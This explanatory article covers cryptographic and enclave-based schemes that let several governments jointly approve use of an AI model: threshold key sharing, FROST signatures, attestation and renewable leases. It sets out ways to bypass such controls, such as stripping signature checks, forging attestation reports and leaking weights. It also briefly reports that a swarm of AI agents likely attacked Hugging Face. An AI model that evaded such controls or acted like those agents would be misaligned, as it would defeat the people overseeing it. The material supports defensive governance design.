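# Cryptographic joint authorization of AI models by several governments

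## What would it mean for several governments to authorise a model together?

Under joint authorisation, several governments build or own an AI model together and agree that nobody may use it until a set number of them consent. In the cryptographic version, each consent is a key, a signature or a part of the calculation, and the computers cannot run the model without the required number. Nearly everything written about such arrangements still consists of proposals, descriptions of prototypes, or analogies with older systems.

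Suppose that nine states own one model and that six of them must consent before anyone can unlock it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar rule for a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. One of the nine states, which houses half of the computers, wants to use the model to search for flaws in the software that runs a neighbour's power grid. The other eight object, and the founding agreement entitles them to block the search. But if the ninth state has a complete copy of the model and enough chips, its engineers can start the job that afternoon, and the other eight may never find out. Joint authorisation concerns what could stop those engineers from completing the job without the required consent.

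### The acts that need permission

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a usable copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The AI company Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards to models that could help people with basic technical training obtain chemical or biological weapons. In a May 2025 report on these safeguards, the company explained that it guards the weights above all else because a thief could run the model on outside machines, beyond its monitoring. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owners may not notice a theft, and they cannot recall a stolen copy.

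Inference is running a model on an input to get an output. The computer turns the input into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, applying the weights at each layer, to produce the output. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a chatbot typically makes one for every word or piece of a word it writes. Permission to run the model could therefore cover a year, a single session or, in principle, each forward pass.

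Fine-tuning is further training. Each step runs a forward pass, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and then runs a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. The result is a new set of weights, which for the purposes of an agreement is a new model. According to Anthropic's report, a model's safeguards would probably be easy to remove by fine-tuning. If the nine states controlled inference but let any member fine-tune, six of them could approve the use of a model whose behaviour one member had changed without telling the others.

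Deployment connects the model to users, other software and tools. It can leave the weights unchanged, but the same file poses very different risks in a sealed laboratory and on a server where it can send messages and execute code. Instruction is the text that tells a deployed model what to do. A few typed sentences may be enough to start a search for flaws in the power grid, without fine-tuning or a new deployment. This makes instruction the hardest act to control, because the grid's own defenders would type much the same sentences. The machines running the model could reject any standing instruction that lacks the members' signatures, but somebody would still have to judge what each instruction is for.

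An agreement can set a different rule for each of these acts. The nine governments might let any member run an approved version for medical research, but require six to consent to fine-tuning and all nine to consent before anyone publishes the weights.

### Approving, vetoing and stopping

Such a rule usually takes the form k of n, meaning that any k of the n named parties can approve an act, but fewer than k cannot. Under a six of nine rule, 84 different groups of exactly six states could approve an act, as could any larger group. The full list of groups that can act together is called the access structure. A k of n rule gives the simplest kind, since it treats all members alike. Another kind would admit only groups that include a particular state.

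The same numbers determine how many parties can block an act. If six of nine must approve, any four can prevent it by withholding their consent (in general, if k of n must approve, any n − k + 1 can block). Under this rule, silence counts as refusal. Under a veto in the stricter sense, the act goes ahead unless somebody objects, so silence counts as assent. The difference matters most when a ministry is slow to answer or a cable has failed, because the model then stays idle under an approval rule but keeps running under a veto rule.

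The power to approve or veto an act does not include the power to stop it once it is under way. After six states have released a key and the weights are unlocked in a computer's memory, withdrawing one state's consent does not affect the machine. To stop the model, the members need either a switch that can halt the machine while it runs or continuing consent, meaning approval that lapses unless they renew it.

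Proposals for AI institutions already divide these powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project controlled by the United States alone. A board of technical experts would have binding authority, granted by Congress, over training new models and expanding a system's permissions. Emergency pauses would follow a separate process, which technical staff as well as leaders could start. This difference is sensible, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken approval. But the board's authority comes from law, so it depends on the people who operate the system choosing to obey.

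In practice, whoever operates the machines has to stop the model. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 found that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried out an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It could do this because it controlled the clusters, whereas eight governments whose partner held the machines would have had to ask that partner to act.

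### Three meanings of "binding"

A technical rule can bind the members of an agreement by making a forbidden act impossible, slow, or visible to the other members. People often disagree about what these techniques can achieve because they differ on which of these effects they mean.

An act is impossible for a state, in the sense used here, if the state lacks something it needs and no available amount of computing can replace it. Splitting a key properly among several states makes it impossible in this sense for one of them to recover the key alone. Each state holds one share, and if six shares are needed, any smaller number reveals nothing about the key, so a state with five is no better off than a state with one. The guarantee still depends on facts outside the mathematics, because it fails if six states conspire or if an unencrypted copy of the weights survives from training.

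An act is slow when a state can do it alone, but only with time and effort. A state that holds most of a model's layers can train replacements for the missing ones, and a state with good laboratories can try to open a tamper-resistant chip. The value of the delay depends on what the other states can do with it. Six months may be ample if they can cut off the supply of chips in that time or if the model will be out of date by then, but the delay achieves little if they have no plan for using it.

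An act is visible if the state can do it immediately but the others find out. In a 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported a prototype for its own use that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all of its internal traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and this caught one extremely rare and benign fault. Eight partner governments could use a similar check to see whether the ninth had replaced the approved model with a fine-tuned version. The check would not prevent the substitution, and it would miss a second copy running on computers that the check did not cover.

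The three can support one another. For example, a lock that would take a year to break is much more useful if the attempt sets off an alarm in the first week.

### Four families of technique

Engineers would build these gates from four families of technique. With split keys, the members encrypt the weights and divide the key so that any k of them can recover it. They can divide a signing key in a similar way, so that an instruction or a new version of the weights carries a valid signature only if k of them took part. A secure enclave is an area of a processor whose memory is shielded from the machine's owner. The unlocked weights stay inside it, and the chip issues a signed statement of which code it is running, which the other members can check remotely (remote attestation). With divided computation, the members never assemble the usable weights in one place. They compute jointly on secret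 shares (secure multi-party computation, or MPC), compute on encrypted data (homomorphic encryption), or each keep a different part of the model (model splitting). Licensed chips stop or limit their work unless they receive a signed, expiring permission.

The families of methods differ in when they give the members control. A split key lets the members control only the moment of unlocking, while an enclave can extend their control to the time the model is running. Divided computation requires the members, or machines acting for them, to take part in every step. A licensed chip can halt any model running on it, including one the members have never seen.

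### Shared model governance as a research idea

The idea of building consent into a model's computation is recent and goes by the name "shared model governance". In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked whether two or more parties could train a model jointly so that each had to consent to every forward and backward pass. Homomorphic encryption and MPC could do this in principle, and other researchers had made them work on small datasets, but Martic and colleagues judged the overhead too great for training large networks.

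Their alternative was to split the model. In the example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice passes the data through her layer and sends the intermediate numbers to Bob. Bob completes the forward pass, measures the error, works back through his layers and sends Alice the gradients she needs to finish the backward pass. If either party stops responding, both training and inference stop. Each party therefore gives its approval by taking part and doesn't have to file it separately.

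The scheme only slows down a party that wants to use the model without the other's consent. Bob can replace Alice's layer with a new one and retrain, and the experiments measured how much of the original training compute this would take. Martic and colleagues concluded only that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) places the idea in the wider context of what it calls the copy problem: whoever receives a piece of information gains control over its use, and usually no technical limit prevents them from sharing or misusing it. A company solves this for its own model by keeping the weights and giving users revocable access through an interface. Co-owners cannot simply do the same, because one of them would have to hold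 the weights and control the others' access. Giving the weights to a neutral custodian leads to what the paper calls the "recursive oversight problem", because the custodian then knows more than anyone else and someone must oversee it.

One proposal is to divide the authority over how information may flow. A safe-deposit box that needs several keys does this physically, and secure multi-party computation (MPC) could do it for a model. The proposed uses are mostly commercial. Parties that pooled data, computing power or researchers may want a share of the profits, and a firm may let an outside body help govern its model to prove that the firm complies with a law.

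*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions, suggests that shared model governance might serve state-backed institutes that want to collaborate across borders. Section 6.3.2 defines shared model governance as distributing control over training or inference so that neither can proceed unless all parties agree. The section calls for proofs of concept using model splitting, on which Reuel and colleagues found relatively little earlier work; MPC or homomorphic encryption; and secure enclaves, an approach they described as hypothetical at the time. They do not claim that the tools in their catalogue are feasible.

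That definition fits the nine-state case poorly in two ways. First, it requires every government to agree, so one in the middle of an election or a trade dispute could freeze the model for the other eight, which a k-of-n rule is meant to prevent. Second, it covers training and inference but not deployment or instruction. Reuel and colleagues treat permission for particular kinds of request as a separate problem, giving the example of a model that would provide certain help only to certified cybersecurity experts. They call such schemes hypothetical too.

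### The nearest existing practice

AI companies already require more than one person's approval for access to weights. In a July 2023 post, Anthropic recommended that no employee have standing access to critical systems and that each ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a business reason. Its ASL-3 report of May 2025 describes the system in use, in which an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, includes "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging.

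This is a two-person rule with an expiry date, and it resembles continuing consent on a small scale. It differs from a pact between states because both people work for the same company, which also runs the enforcement system and can change it. The rule therefore constrains employees but not the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excludes nation-state attackers and state-compromised insiders from its scope. Nine governments would need to plan for these adversaries in particular, because the party most likely to break the lock is a member government with its own budget and intelligence services.

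The companies do not offer governments a share in this control either. In a security document for its programme for working with countries, OpenAI states that no individual or entity gains access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval.

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 customers needed clearance from the United States government before they could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, the government requested this customer-by-customer clearance, probably under an executive order that calls for voluntary review of new models. One state acted alone, it controlled only deployment, and it relied on OpenAI complying with a request. The nine-state lock would need several states and a mechanism that works against an unwilling holder. On 26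 January 2026, Forethought proposed dividing the encrypted weights only "if technically feasible".

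## How can a key or a signature be split among governments?

Split keys have the oldest and most settled mathematics of the four families of technique. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979, and the schemes for joint signing and joint decryption described below all build on it. Governments would split only the key to the encrypted weights, because the key is a few dozen bytes long, whereas each share of the weights would be as large as the model.

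### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

Suppose five governments want any three of them to be able to recover a key. A real key is a number with more than 70 digits, but the key in this example is the number 7. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing the result of each step by 17 and keeping only the remainder, so every number lies between 0 and 16.

The party that splits the key is the dealer. It makes the key the constant term of a polynomial and picks the other coefficients at random. A rule of k of n needs a polynomial of degree k − 1, so for three of five the dealer might choose

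f(x) = 7 + 5x + x²

Government 1 receives f(1), which is 13. For Government 2, f(2) is 21, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17, so its share is 4. The five shares, calculated the same way, are 13, 4, 14, 9 and 6. The key is f(0), which no government receives.

Three points determine a quadratic curve, just as two points determine a straight line. To find its value at zero, governments 1, 2 and 3 each multiply their share by a weight and add the results. The weight depends only on who is taking part: for government i, it is the product of j / (j − i) over every other participant j. Government 1's weight is therefore 2/1 × 3/2 = 3, and the same rule gives −3 for government 2 and 1 for government 3. The sum is

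3 × 13 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 14 = 41

and 41 leaves a remainder of 7, the key. Governments 3, 4 and 5 would use the weights 10, −15 and 6 on their own shares and also arrive at 7.

Governments 1 and 2 cannot recover the key by themselves. They know their shares, 13 and 4, and if the missing share is y, the key is 27 + y modulo 17. A missing share of 14 would make the key 7, while 7 would make it 0 and 15 would make it 8. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one value of y, and the dealer's random choices made all of them equally likely, so more computing power would not help the two governments find the key.

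### Catching a bad dealer

A dealer could give government 1 the number 12 instead of 13. Nobody would notice until governments 1, 2 and 3 tried to recover the key and got the wrong one, 4, and then government 1 would look like the saboteur. Paul Feldman's verifiable secret sharing (1987) lets each government check its share when it arrives. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, includes Feldman's method in its specification of a joint signing protocol.

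The dealer publishes a disguised form of each coefficient, using a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. In the small example, the dealer raises 8 to the power of each coefficient, modulo 103. (The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat after 17 steps, so they fit arithmetic modulo 17.) The coefficients 7, 5 and 1 become 72, 14 and 8. Government 1 multiplies the three published numbers and gets 72 × 14 × 8 = 8,064, which is 30 modulo 103. It then raises 8 to the power of its share, 13, and also gets 30, so the share is correct. A share of 12 would have given 81. Government i first raises the second published number to the power i and the third to the power i², then does the same check.

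The test works only if all five governments see the same published numbers, and Connolly and colleagues require the governments to abandon the procedure if the numbers differ. Publishing these numbers also weakens the secrecy slightly. With numbers this small, anyone can run through the powers of 8 and find that 72 is the seventh. With numbers of the size used in practice, no known method can do this in a feasible time on an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could.

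A dealer that passes every test still knows the key. According to Connolly and colleagues, the governments have to trust it to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them after handing out the shares. No government can verify that the dealer has deleted them.

### Generating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each government picks a random number, splits it with its own polynomial, publishes the disguised coefficients and sends one share to each of the others. Each government tests the shares it receives and adds them to the one it kept. Adding polynomials also adds their constant terms, so these totals are valid shares of the sum of the five random numbers. If the governments picked 4, 9, 1, 15 and 12, the sum would be 41 and the key would again be 7. No government calculates that sum, because each knows only its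 own number.

The public half of the key is 72, which anyone can find by multiplying the five published constants. The protocol also needs rules for when a government receives a bad share, or waits to see what the others publish so that it can influence the resulting key. Connolly and colleagues mention distributed key generation as an alternative to a dealer but do not specify a protocol, so governments adopting their signing scheme would have to agree on one separately.

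Removing the dealer does nothing about unencrypted copies of the weights left over from training.

### Signing with shares

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. FROST produces a kind known as a Schnorr signature. A single signer with the secret key s would proceed as follows:

1. Pick a random number r, to be used only once (a nonce), and disguise it as R, in the same way as the coefficients above.
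2. Feed R, the public key and the message into a hash function, which turns any data into a scrambled number of fixed size. The result, c, is the challenge.
3. Calculate z = r + c × s. The signature is the pair R and z.

In the small example, a machine checks the signature by raising 8 to the power z and comparing the result with R times the public key to the power c. Calculating z involves the secret key only in a multiplication and an addition, so several governments can each supply part of the sum.

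FROST does this in two rounds, usually with the help of a coordinator that passes messages between the signers. In round one, each participating government generates two nonces and sends the coordinator their disguised forms. In round two, the coordinator sends every participant the message and the complete list of disguised nonces. Each government hashes these together with the public key and its own identifier to obtain a binding factor, then calculates its part of the signature:

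part = first nonce + binding factor × second nonce + weight × share × challenge

The coordinator adds the parts. Suppose the nonces of governments 1, 2 and 3, once combined with their binding factors, are 5, 9 and 4, and the challenge is 2. Their parts are 15, 2 and 15, which add up to 32 and leave a remainder of 15 when divided by 17. A single signer with the whole key, 7, and a nonce of 18, which leaves a remainder of 1, would calculate 1 + 2 × 7 = 15. The governments therefore produce the same signature without anyone using the whole key.

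The binding factor ties each part to one message and one list of participants. This protects against forgery attacks that worked on earlier joint Schnorr schemes, but it doesn't make nonces safe to reuse. If a government used the same nonces for several signatures, the other participants would have enough equations to solve for its share. A government could reuse nonces without noticing if it restored its signing computer from an old backup.

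The protocol also stops if any chosen participant drops out or sends a wrong part. The coordinator can test each part to find out who sent a bad one, but Connolly and colleagues leave the surrounding software to detect when a participant doesn't respond and to retry with other signers. They name another protocol, ROAST, that adds resilience to these failures. The coordinator holds no secrets and could not forge a signature even with the help of two of the five governments, but it could stall the process by not forwarding messages. Governments that don't want one state to have that power can do without a coordinator and send all messages to one another.

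These methods do not help a government that signs messages without checking them. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message, so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". If the message is only the hash of a weights file, an official cannot tell from the hash whether it belongs to the approved model. The government has to calculate the hash itself from a file that its experts have examined.

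### Decrypting without assembling the key

Recovering a key from its shares puts the whole key on one machine, which can then open everything the key protects, including later versions of the model. Threshold decryption avoids this. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), a document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines threshold schemes as those in which the parties carry out the operation without combining the secret key in any one place.

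The five governments can use the same key as before, with its public half of 72. The site that encrypts the weights picks a random number, say 3. It raises 8 to that power, which gives 100, and attaches the 100 to the encrypted file. It also raises 72 to the power 3, which gives 79, uses the 79 to lock the file's key, and deletes both the 3 and the 79. To reverse the lock, governments 1, 2 and 3 each raise 100 to the power of their share and publish the results, which are 14, 81 and 61. Anyone can now combine the three numbers, with the usual weights as exponents:

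14³ × 81⁻³ × 61¹ = 79 (modulo 103)

The 79 unlocks only this file. If the next version of the model uses a different random number, the governments have to cooperate again to open it. Practical protocols also make each government prove that it used its real share, since one wrong number would spoil the result.

The governments keep their key divided, but whoever combines the three numbers learns the file's key and can decrypt the weights. Brandão and Peralta allow for schemes in which the decrypted result also comes out in shares, which would suit a group that never wants the whole result in one place.

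### One joint signature or several separate ones

In a much simpler method, each government signs the approval with its own ordinary key, and the machine counts the valid signatures. Both methods enforce the same k of n rule, but they leave different evidence.

A FROST signature looks like one from a single signer, and it verifies under the same public key whichever three governments took part. Outsiders cannot tell which governments signed, although the participants and the coordinator know. This anonymity could help a government that wants to approve an act without inviting pressure from a rival or from its own opposition, but it would also make it harder to establish who agreed after an accident. Separate signatures give each government a record of its approval that it can show to its parliament and that its partners can use to hold it accountable.

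With separate signatures, the machine also stores the rule, as five public keys and an instruction to require signatures matching any three of them. An inspector can read the rule, but anyone able to change the machine's software can alter it. With a joint signature, the machine stores only one public key, and the governments set the rule by how they split the matching secret key. They can change who holds shares of it without changing the machine, which is useful if the public key is fixed in hardware. But an inspector cannot tell from the machine whether signing still takes three of the five governments or whether one of them has obtained the whole secret key.

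Signature size matters little here because a model's weights fill many gigabytes. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, gives 2,420 bytes for a signature under the smallest version of ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. Six of these would take up 14,520 bytes, compared with 64 for one FROST signature of the common Ed25519 type. Such sizes are a problem for GPS signals, one of Regenscheid's examples.

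A handful of governments that approve a new model every few months would probably do better with separate signatures, unless secrecy or fixed hardware requires a joint one. They could also use both. Each government would sign the request for the archive, and the group would then issue one joint signature for the machines.

### Refreshing shares, and losing a member

An intelligence service may steal one share this year and another the next. To make old thefts useless, the governments can replace all the shares without changing the key. Each government contributes a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, such as 4x + 2x², and they add all of these, so no single government knows their sum.

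| Government | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 13 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Added amount | 6 | 16 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| New share | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The new shares of governments 1, 2 and 3 give 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 10 = 7, so the key is unchanged. A thief who combined government 1's old share with the new shares of governments 2 and 3 would get 6 instead. For the same reason, a government that is offline during the refresh can't use its old share afterwards and needs a new one from the others.

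The same idea allows the group to change its size or threshold. Three current members each split their share among everyone in the new group, and each of them combines the pieces they receive into one new share. This requires as many members as using the key does, so a group that cannot get three approvals cannot expel anyone either.

Refreshing protects the key only if the governments delete their old shares. Suppose government 5 leaves with its old share of 6. That share is useless on its own and can't be combined with the new ones. But if governments 1 and 2 have secretly kept their old shares of 13 and 4, the three can still recover the key, 7, because refreshing didn't change it. Other states can't verify that a share was deleted, and a departing member has little reason to delete its own. The remaining members therefore have to assume that the old share still exists and count how many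 other old shares could be combined with it. Under a six-of-nine rule, if six members left without a refresh in between, they would together hold enough shares to recover the key.

When a government leaves the arrangement, the safest response is to create a new key. This works well for signatures, because the machines can stop accepting the old key. It works less well for encrypted weights, because the new key protects only new copies. Anyone who kept the old encrypted file can still open it with enough old shares.

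### Rules more complicated than k of n

Some agreements may need a rule that treats members differently, and governments can build one by combining simple sharings. Suppose nine states want to require the host state, where the machines are located, and any five of the other eight. To share the key 7, the dealer picks a random number, say 10, and calculates that the other number must be 14, because 10 + 14 = 24, which leaves 7 after subtracting 17. The dealer gives the 10 to the host state and splits the 14 among the others with a five-of-eight sharing. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key.

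If the members form two blocs, the dealer can split the 10 among the three members of one bloc so that any two can recover it, and the 14 among the six members of the other so that any four can. Both blocs then have to agree. To add another route to approval, perhaps for a small emergency council, the dealer shares the same key a second time, independently of the first. To give a member more votes, the dealer gives it more shares.

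In principle, these methods can implement any rule under which adding a member to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. One could list the smallest groups that may act and split the key separately for each. If any six of nine governments may act, this requires 84 splits and leaves each government holding 56 pieces, whereas Shamir's scheme gives each government only one. Designers therefore look for a description of the rule that requires as few splits as possible.

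The condition rules out a veto in the strict sense, where a government that stays silent is counted as agreeing. A share can help unlock a key but cannot cancel other shares, so letting an objection override six approvals would require a machine programmed to wait for objections.

Signing and decryption use the same weighted sums, so the combined rules should work for both. Connolly and colleagues specify FROST only for k-of-n rules, but Brandão and Peralta expressly accept other access structures in the schemes they invite.

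### The state of standards in 2026

Governments cannot yet adopt a finished international standard for splitting a key or a signature. RFC 9591 describes FROST in enough detail to implement, but Connolly and colleagues note that it represents a research group's consensus and "is not a standard". NIST still lists its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft from August 2022.

NIST released its call for threshold schemes on 20 January 2026. According to Brandão and Peralta, the purpose is to gather reference material for experts to examine in public, which may inform later recommendations. Each team presents a short preview, then submits a full package with a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. By October 2026, NIST had listed 60 previews from three rounds. Full packages were originally due on 19 October, but NIST now says it will confirm the deadlines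 only after the third round of talks, which ended on 13 October. In the call, NIST planned a first report on the submissions for about 2027.

The previews cover most of the tools that the nine governments would need:

| Purpose | Examples among the previews |
|---|---|
| Joint Schnorr signatures | FROST, FaFROST, Gargos |
| Joint ML-DSA signatures | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS |
| Joint FALCON signatures | ATMACA |
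| Joint hash-based signatures | Haystack |
| Threshold decryption | Adamas, THQC |
| Distributed key generation | TORTL |
| Verifiable secret sharing | PiVer |

ML-DSA, FALCON and the hash-based signatures matter because a large quantum computer would break FROST and ordinary Schnorr signatures. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures and public-key encryption by 2035, though it may still permit them alongside a quantum-resistant scheme. Splitting an ML-DSA key is harder than splitting a Schnorr key. ML-DSA depends on numbers staying small, but the weights used to combine Shamir shares can be large. The signer also has to discard any signing attempt that would leak information about the key, and a group has to do this together without revealing the discarded attempts.

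Protecting decryption against quantum computers is more urgent than protecting signatures, because a spy can copy an encrypted model today and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. A forged signature is useful only while some machine still accepts the key. Decryption may also be harder to split among governments. Brandão and Peralta think complete threshold versions of NIST's standard methods for establishing keys are likely to be impractical, because those methods include hashing and similar steps that are hard to divide.

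The call requires proof that a scheme protects the key when some parties actively cheat. A technical argument is enough for security against an attacker who chooses its targets while the protocol is running, as a hostile intelligence service might well do. Teams must also discuss how their scheme would recover from leaked shares, but they do not have to implement this.

For now, governments that want joint approvals that can withstand a quantum computer can each sign separately with ML-DSA. ML-DSA is already a standard, and counting signatures requires no new cryptography. Quantum-resistant schemes that let governments produce a single signature together are still candidates, and outside experts have only begun to examine them.

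### The machine that has to refuse

Much of the practical experience with these tools comes from cryptocurrencies. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, count blockchain developers among the earliest widespread adopters of threshold and multi-party cryptography. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and they reject any payment that lacks a valid signature. A thief who altered the software on one computer to accept an invalid payment would gain nothing, because the others would still reject it.

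A model's weights have no such network around them. If the ninth state holds an unencrypted copy, its engineers can delete the line of code that checks for six signatures, and the model will run as before. The mathematics determines who can produce a valid signature, but it can't make a machine check for one. Encryption gives stronger protection until the weights are decrypted, because nobody can run the model without enough shares of the key. After that, protection depends on the machine that holds the weights, which must block any use the members have not approved and must not release a copy. A secure enclave could serve as that machine.

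## How would a secure enclave hold a model until enough governments approve?

A secure enclave can apply the governments' rule on a machine owned by one of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, describes the features that make this possible. The hardware attests the program, shields its memory even from the machine's own operating system, and disables the debugging tools that would let an engineer pause and inspect the program.

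In the systems companies have demonstrated so far, one or two parties control the key. Requiring approval from six of nine governments would mean combining those systems with split keys, which is still a proposal.

### One release, step by step

The governments first encrypt the weights with a data key, which is a random 32-byte number. They then encrypt the data key with their joint public key, so that decrypting it takes six of the nine shares of the matching private key. The host state can store the encrypted weights on any disk.

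The governments also agree on the program that will run the model. Experts from each country read the source code, compile it and calculate its measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters a single character. Two compilations of the same code often differ in trivial ways, such as an embedded date, so the programmers have to remove these differences before nine governments can get the same measurement. They can do this for software of moderate size. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in enclaves, says two independent builds of its toolkit matched across 5,948 files (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

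NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a single company can release a model's key to a machine that somebody else operates. With nine governments in the company's place, a release could go like this:

1. The host state starts the approved program in an enclave. The program can reach the encrypted weights but has no key to them.
2. Each government sends the enclave a fresh random number.
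3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys for receiving messages and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report containing the random numbers, the new public key, the program's measurement and the state of the firmware, the chip's built-in software. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, supplies a similar report about itself.
5. Each government compares the reports with what it approved. If everything matches, it applies its share to the locked data key and encrypts the result with the enclave's new public key.
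6. When six results have arrived, the enclave combines them, recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The encryption in step 5 matters because anyone who collects enough of these results can combine them, as in any threshold decryption. The host state's network carries the messages, but only the enclave can read them.

The host state might try to cheat by starting a genuine enclave, copying its report and sending the governments a public key of its own. The processor's signature covers the enclave's public key, so the governments would notice the swap. The other items in the report block other tricks:

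| Item in the report | What each government compares it with | What a mismatch may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | The number it has just sent | An old report, replayed |
| Program measurement | The hash it calculated from the source code | An altered program |
| Firmware version | Its list of acceptable versions | A chip with a known flaw |
| Security settings | Debugging off, memory protection on | An enclave that the owner can inspect |
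| GPU report | The approved type of chip and mode | Weights about to enter an unprotected chip |

The system should withhold the key if any check finds a mismatch. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* makes this a condition of a sound system, along with a log that records each check and each release but no prompts, answers or weights.

NVIDIA's procedure has one verifier, which checks the reports, and one key service, which acts on the result. Each of the nine governments would have to run its own verifier, because whoever ran a shared one could approve any machine. All nine would still depend on the chip makers, whose keys are ultimately used to authenticate the reports. An attacker who extracted a signing key from a chip, as a host state with physical possession might, could forge reports with valid signatures.

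### Getting two organisations to approve one program

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined ran a small trial of the human side of this procedure, in which separate organisations agree on what an enclave may do. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which involved staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. In the scenario, the institute wanted to question a model without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the weights from the institute. GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for the secret questions.

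Each organisation put its material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes and submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Both organisations reviewed the code and signed it. An enclave in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, then received the real material over encrypted connections and ran the program. It sent the results only to the researcher and shut down.

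The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Participants spent about 96% of that time preparing and approving the job. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) says only that the evaluation in the same trial ran in under two hours once the material was in the enclave. A short test on five rows of data is far easier to review than the complete software for serving a large model. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

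Beers and Toner conclude that a government body and a company can negotiate and enforce shared control over evaluations. They expect the largest models to require significant engineering but consider the basic research problems solved. The trial supports their conclusion about shared control only for two cooperative partners with nothing at stake. Both had to approve, so the trial did not show how a group could proceed without a reluctant or absent member. The researcher could see the model's architecture, and the job did not involve fine-tuning or renewed consent. Trask and colleagues did not set out to test the attestation, and they left clusters of GPUs to future work.

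OpenMined has since helped run a trial with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation group AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, with unreleased prompts. The tests ran in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. By OpenMined's account, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

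This is closer to the governments' problem, since a state institute put its secrets on machines owned by the company that was not supposed to see them. But those secrets were prompts, and the weights stayed in their owner's cloud. The nine states would need an enclave to hide the weights from the state that owns the machines.

### Why a single release is weak

A government can use a matching measurement to confirm which program is running, but it still has to judge whether that program is safe. As Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, if the approved program includes a function that exports the weights, attestation does not remove it. The program could also leak the weights by accident, for example if an error log records too much or a crash writes the contents of memory to an ordinary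 disk.

Maintenance access is another risk. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes a program without unnecessary components or interactive administrator access, but it allows for a "break-glass path", an emergency way in that needs separate approval. A state that could use this path alone could bypass the six-of-nine rule, so the governments would have to leave the path out or require six approvals to open it.

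A single leak of the weights is enough to end the arrangement. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes.

Even if the program never leaks, a single release gives the governments no way to stop the model later. If they discover a serious flaw a month after approving the model, the enclave can keep running it for as long as the machine has power.

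### Short leases and continuing consent

The governments can keep some control by approving a program that stops unless they renew its permission. Under a 24-hour lease, for example, the enclave could start requesting renewal after 12 hours. Each government would send a new random number, check a new set of reports and sign a statement containing the enclave's public key and the new expiry time. Six valid signatures would extend the lease. Without them, the program would stop accepting requests when the lease expired and erase the data key and the weights from processor and GPU memory. Restarting the model would require a new release with six contributions.

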